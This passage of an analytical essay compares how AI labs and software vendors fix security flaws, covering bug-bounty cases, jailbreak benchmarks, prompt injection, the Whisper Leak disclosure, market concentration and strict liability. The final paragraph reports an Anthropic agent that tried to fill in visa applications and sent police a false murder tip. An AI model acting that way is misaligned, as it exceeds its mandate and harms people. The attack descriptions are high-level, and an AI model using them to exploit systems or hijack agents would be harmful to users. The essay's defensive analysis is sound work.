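*Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026), the Hacktron researchers' own account, makes their case look less like a refusal by OpenAI to act. They broke into the forum through its image uploads, then used a fault in OpenAI's sign-in system to reach employees' ChatGPT accounts. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. According to their timeline, OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after their first report.

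In the New York Times story that DT Next reprinted, OpenAI objected to the researchers' approach. Its bounty rules had excluded tests on the forum, which another company, Discourse, hosted, and OpenAI later specified that the reward was only for the fault on its own side. OpenAI accepted the flaw at once, so the dispute was over how far the researchers had gone. Hacktron thanked OpenAI for its "fast resolution", though it had a commercial reason to be polite. In November, *Partnering with OpenAI*, by Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, announced that the two companies would look for flaws in OpenAI's systems together.

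Objective-See's report, which had stalled at first, concerned a flaw that was harder to exploit. Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) notes that an attacker would first have needed malware on the victim's computer, and that no evidence of real attacks had emerged. The flaw Parameter reported was more dangerous. Goyal (2026) explains in *Do the Math* that an attacker could read a victim's private conversations if the victim simply opened a link. OpenAI confirmed that report in three days and fixed the flaw in eight, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку*. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI then raised its top reward to nearly $172,000.

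OpenAI handled these flaws much as a software vendor would, and faster than most. In two of the cases it had the advantage of being able to change software on its own servers, without waiting for customers to install anything. These are also cases that the finders chose to publicise, so they may not be typical, and OpenAI employees told The New York Times that hackers were still sending warnings about other open flaws. OpenAI closed a hole in its sign-in system within a day, while the people who reported the cipher jailbreak were still holding back their findings months later to give the labs time to work on it.

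### Fixes that lower a rate

A patch usually removes a specific mistake in the code. OpenAI fixed the Objective-See flaw with version 26.924.20706 of its Mac app, so customers can check their version number to see whether they have the fix. A new safety classifier makes an attack succeed less often, but some attempts usually still get through.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, reports that 11.08% of answers to hazardous requests were unsafe without a jailbreak and 18.65% were unsafe with one, across the models and attacks tested. The difference is one of degree, so a lab could remove the whole effect of the jailbreaks and its model would still give some unsafe answers.

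Ordinary customers can't easily measure such improvements. Suppose a fix halves an attack's success rate, from 4% to 2%. A customer who tries the attack 200 times on each version should see about eight successes before the fix and four after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would need about 1,100 tries on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. She would also have to know the attack, which the lab has good reason to keep secret.

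Specialists can do better. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts the universal jailbreaks its testers found in each model, searching both at random and with expert guidance. Expert guidance found ten that worked for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the four other areas tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI could truthfully have advertised the biology result, even though the new model was no safer in the other areas.

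The testers found no universal jailbreaks in the latest Claude and GPT models, but a better search might find some. In the models where they did find jailbreaks, they found roughly ten times as many with expert guidance as with random search.

Customers also can't assume that a fix in one model will carry over to the next. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It also cites a benchmark on which more capable models were more vulnerable to instructions hidden in documents (a correlation of 0.64), perhaps because they follow instructions better. Anthropic's recent models, however, became harder to hijack as they became more capable.

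Software vendors patched faster because customers could compare them. When one database company patched and its rival did not, customers could see how many days the rival lagged. This comparison is weaker for AI labs, because a lab that blocks only the published prompt can announce a fix on the same day as a rival that has retrained its classifier, and both will look equally quick.

### How long fixes take

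Software researchers can still measure delays in fixing flaws year by year. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI has changed the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, one of the programmes behind Jo's browser data. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The programme's 120-day deadline probably explains this steady pace better than any change in competition. Medians for Google's Chrome browser were shorter, at 36 to 45 days in 2026.

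No published study appears to compare how long AI labs take to fix jailbreaks or prompt injections. Such studies are possible for software because its flaws normally get a number in a public catalogue called CVE. AI flaws rarely get a comparable record. The cipher researchers note that jailbreaks get no CVE numbers and that labs often don't discuss them publicly. Even if the dates were known, researchers would have to decide how far an attack's success rate must fall before the flaw counts as fixed.

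The closest thing to a comparison involves a privacy flaw. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how someone could infer what a user was discussing with a chatbot by watching the user's encrypted internet traffic. The researchers told 28 AI providers about the flaw in June 2025 and waited until November to publish.

| Provider | Fix in place |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | September 2025 |
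| Microsoft | October 2025 |
| Other providers | Some declined to fix it and several never replied |

The four named providers took roughly two to four months, about the same as software vendors. Mistral and Microsoft may have hurried because OpenAI and xAI had acted, but they may also have been working toward the November publication. If any flaw were to get a quick response, it should have been this one, because it exposed customers and labs could reduce it without blocking anyone's requests. Some providers still chose to leave it open although several rivals had fixed it, and they have less reason to act on a jailbreak.

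### When one lab's fix exposes the others

One vendor's patch exposes the others because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Hacktron's break-in relied on a similar difference. The maintainers of libheif, an image-decoding library, had changed the faulty code a year earlier without labelling the change as a security fix. The version shipped with Discourse's software still lacked some of the library's repairs, which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 identified when Hacktron asked it to inspect that version. Many other companies' products also include libheif.

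Slow vendors then have little time to patch. SoK looked at flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA added, within 90 days of publication, to its list of flaws attackers are confirmed to be using. In each year from 2022 to 2026, half of them were added within two to five days.

A safety classifier is much harder to study than a software patch because it runs on the lab's own computers. Outsiders can send it prompts and see which ones it blocks. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working learns that the lab fixed something, but he already had the jailbreak. An attacker without it may notice only that the model has started refusing harmless questions on some topic. That might tell him where to start looking in rivals' models, but it is far less informative than the changed lines in a patch.

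Three other routes could expose a lab's rivals. The lab might describe the technique when it announces the fix, though it can choose how much to reveal. The finder might publish once the lab has acted. Or anyone might be able to download the model, so attackers could run the old and new versions side by side. The fix achieves less in that case, because attackers can keep using the old version.

People who find flaws are often cautious about publishing them. MLCommons treats the release of its jailbreak results as irreversible, so it considers the worst realistic harm before each decision. Such caution protects the public while a flaw remains unfixed, but it also removes much of the kind of pressure that one software vendor's patch put on other vendors.

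A rival lab may not know that it has the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports don't normally pass them on, so a finder whose jailbreak works on many models has to report it to each developer. In software, CERT/CC could tell every affected vendor about the same flaw. With help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers at once. If finders used it and set one deadline for all the labs, they would restore some of the pressure that sped up software patches.

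Prompt injection is closer to the software case than jailbreaking is in one respect, because it can harm a lab's own customers. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page can target the agents that are still vulnerable, so when one lab fixes the flaw, customers of a slower lab may face more attacks. Attackers may also move to a slower lab's model after a jailbreak fix, but most of their victims are not that lab's customers.

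### How concentrated the AI market is

In Jo's study, browser makers patched faster when the market was more concentrated, as measured by the sum of squared market shares. Patches came about 28 days sooner at the highest score, 5,750, than at the lowest, 2,500.

For AI, the result depends on what counts as a share. Pew found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 8% used Grok. These aren't market shares, because many people use more than one. Dividing each by their total of 76 gives 58%, 32% and 11%, and the squares add up to about 4,500. Including other chatbots would lower the figure, to about 2,200 if four more each had 10% of adults.

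American government agencies' use of AI is another partial guide. Based on the supplier counts in the 2025 inventory that Reuters reviewed, the score is about 3,500 if many small suppliers shared the uses that didn't go to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI, and 4,200 if one company supplied them all. For business spending, the trend is clearer than the level, because OpenAI has been losing share to Anthropic and Google.

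These rough scores nearly all fall within the browser range, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Pew counted somebody who opened ChatGPT once the same as somebody who uses it all day, and the inventory counted projects regardless of size. Browser makers also earned roughly in proportion to use, whereas a lab may earn most of its revenue from a small group of programmers.

Four fifths of large companies in the a16z survey were using or testing at least three families of models, which suggests that loyalty to a single supplier is less common among them than it was among browser users. In Jo's model, every firm spends more on security when fewer users are loyal. If Jo's estimate applied to AI, the difference between concentration scores of 2,200 and 4,500 would change fix times by about 19 days. Concentration is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that labs respond differently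 from software vendors. Labs and vendors differ much more in which flaws they accept and in how easily customers can check a fix.

### Liability in place of customers

Lawsuits played little part in speeding up software patches. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses that bugs cause, and American courts have generally enforced those terms. Vendors patched mainly because they feared for their sales and reputation. If AI customers don't put that pressure on labs over jailbreaks, legal pressure might be needed instead.

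*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing interest in making AI companies pay for harm even when they were not careless. Many places apply the same rule to tiger owners, who must pay if the animal hurts somebody, however strong the cage. Under the more usual rule of negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Strict liability would remove two of the difficulties with AI fixes. Under negligence, a court must decide whether a safeguard was good enough, and a lab can point out that its rivals' models had the same flaw. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to judge the safeguard, so a lab that halves an attack's success rate can expect to pay for about half as much harm, even if outsiders can't measure the improvement. Its rivals' flaws also don't excuse it, so dilution of blame no longer lowers *g*, the expected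 legal and regulatory cost in the decision rule.

In the invented example, a lab whose three rivals shared its flaw left the flaw open, because a fix would cost $24 million and was worth only $12 million to the lab. Suppose that leaving the flaw open for a quarter has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to strangers, and that a court would make the lab pay for all of it. Then *g* rises from $4 million to $20 million, the fix is worth $28 million, and the lab makes it. But if victims can trace only half of such harm to the lab's model, *g* is $10 million, the fix is worth $18 million, and the lab leaves the flaw open.

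Tracing harm to a particular lab is the weak point. A hospital has to discover that its attacker used an AI model, and which one. The lab can then argue that the attacker would have got the same help from a rival's model, so its own model made no difference. If courts accept that argument, blame will again be diluted among the labs. Courts could avoid this by asking what the attacker could have done if every lab had fixed the flaw.

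The European Union has already extended strict liability to software, including AI systems. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation for injury and for some damage to property and data, but a hospital couldn't claim for lost records.

Kahn lists several drawbacks of strict liability. It might not work, it could discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download, and it might push labs into their customers' lines of business. Developers of downloadable models would have to pay for harm from copies they can neither monitor nor repair. A lab that pays for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run the chatbot or coding service itself, to control how people use the model. The threat of liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a court can't collect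 more than a lab is worth.

Strict liability could also make labs less willing to look for their own failures. Anthropic found three of its break-ins by searching its records, and under strict liability each discovery could have become evidence against it. A duty to report would counter this. Kahn notes that in October 2026 the White House ordered the leading labs to disclose any known incidents of rogue AI immediately and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. The order came after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only recently found them in its records.
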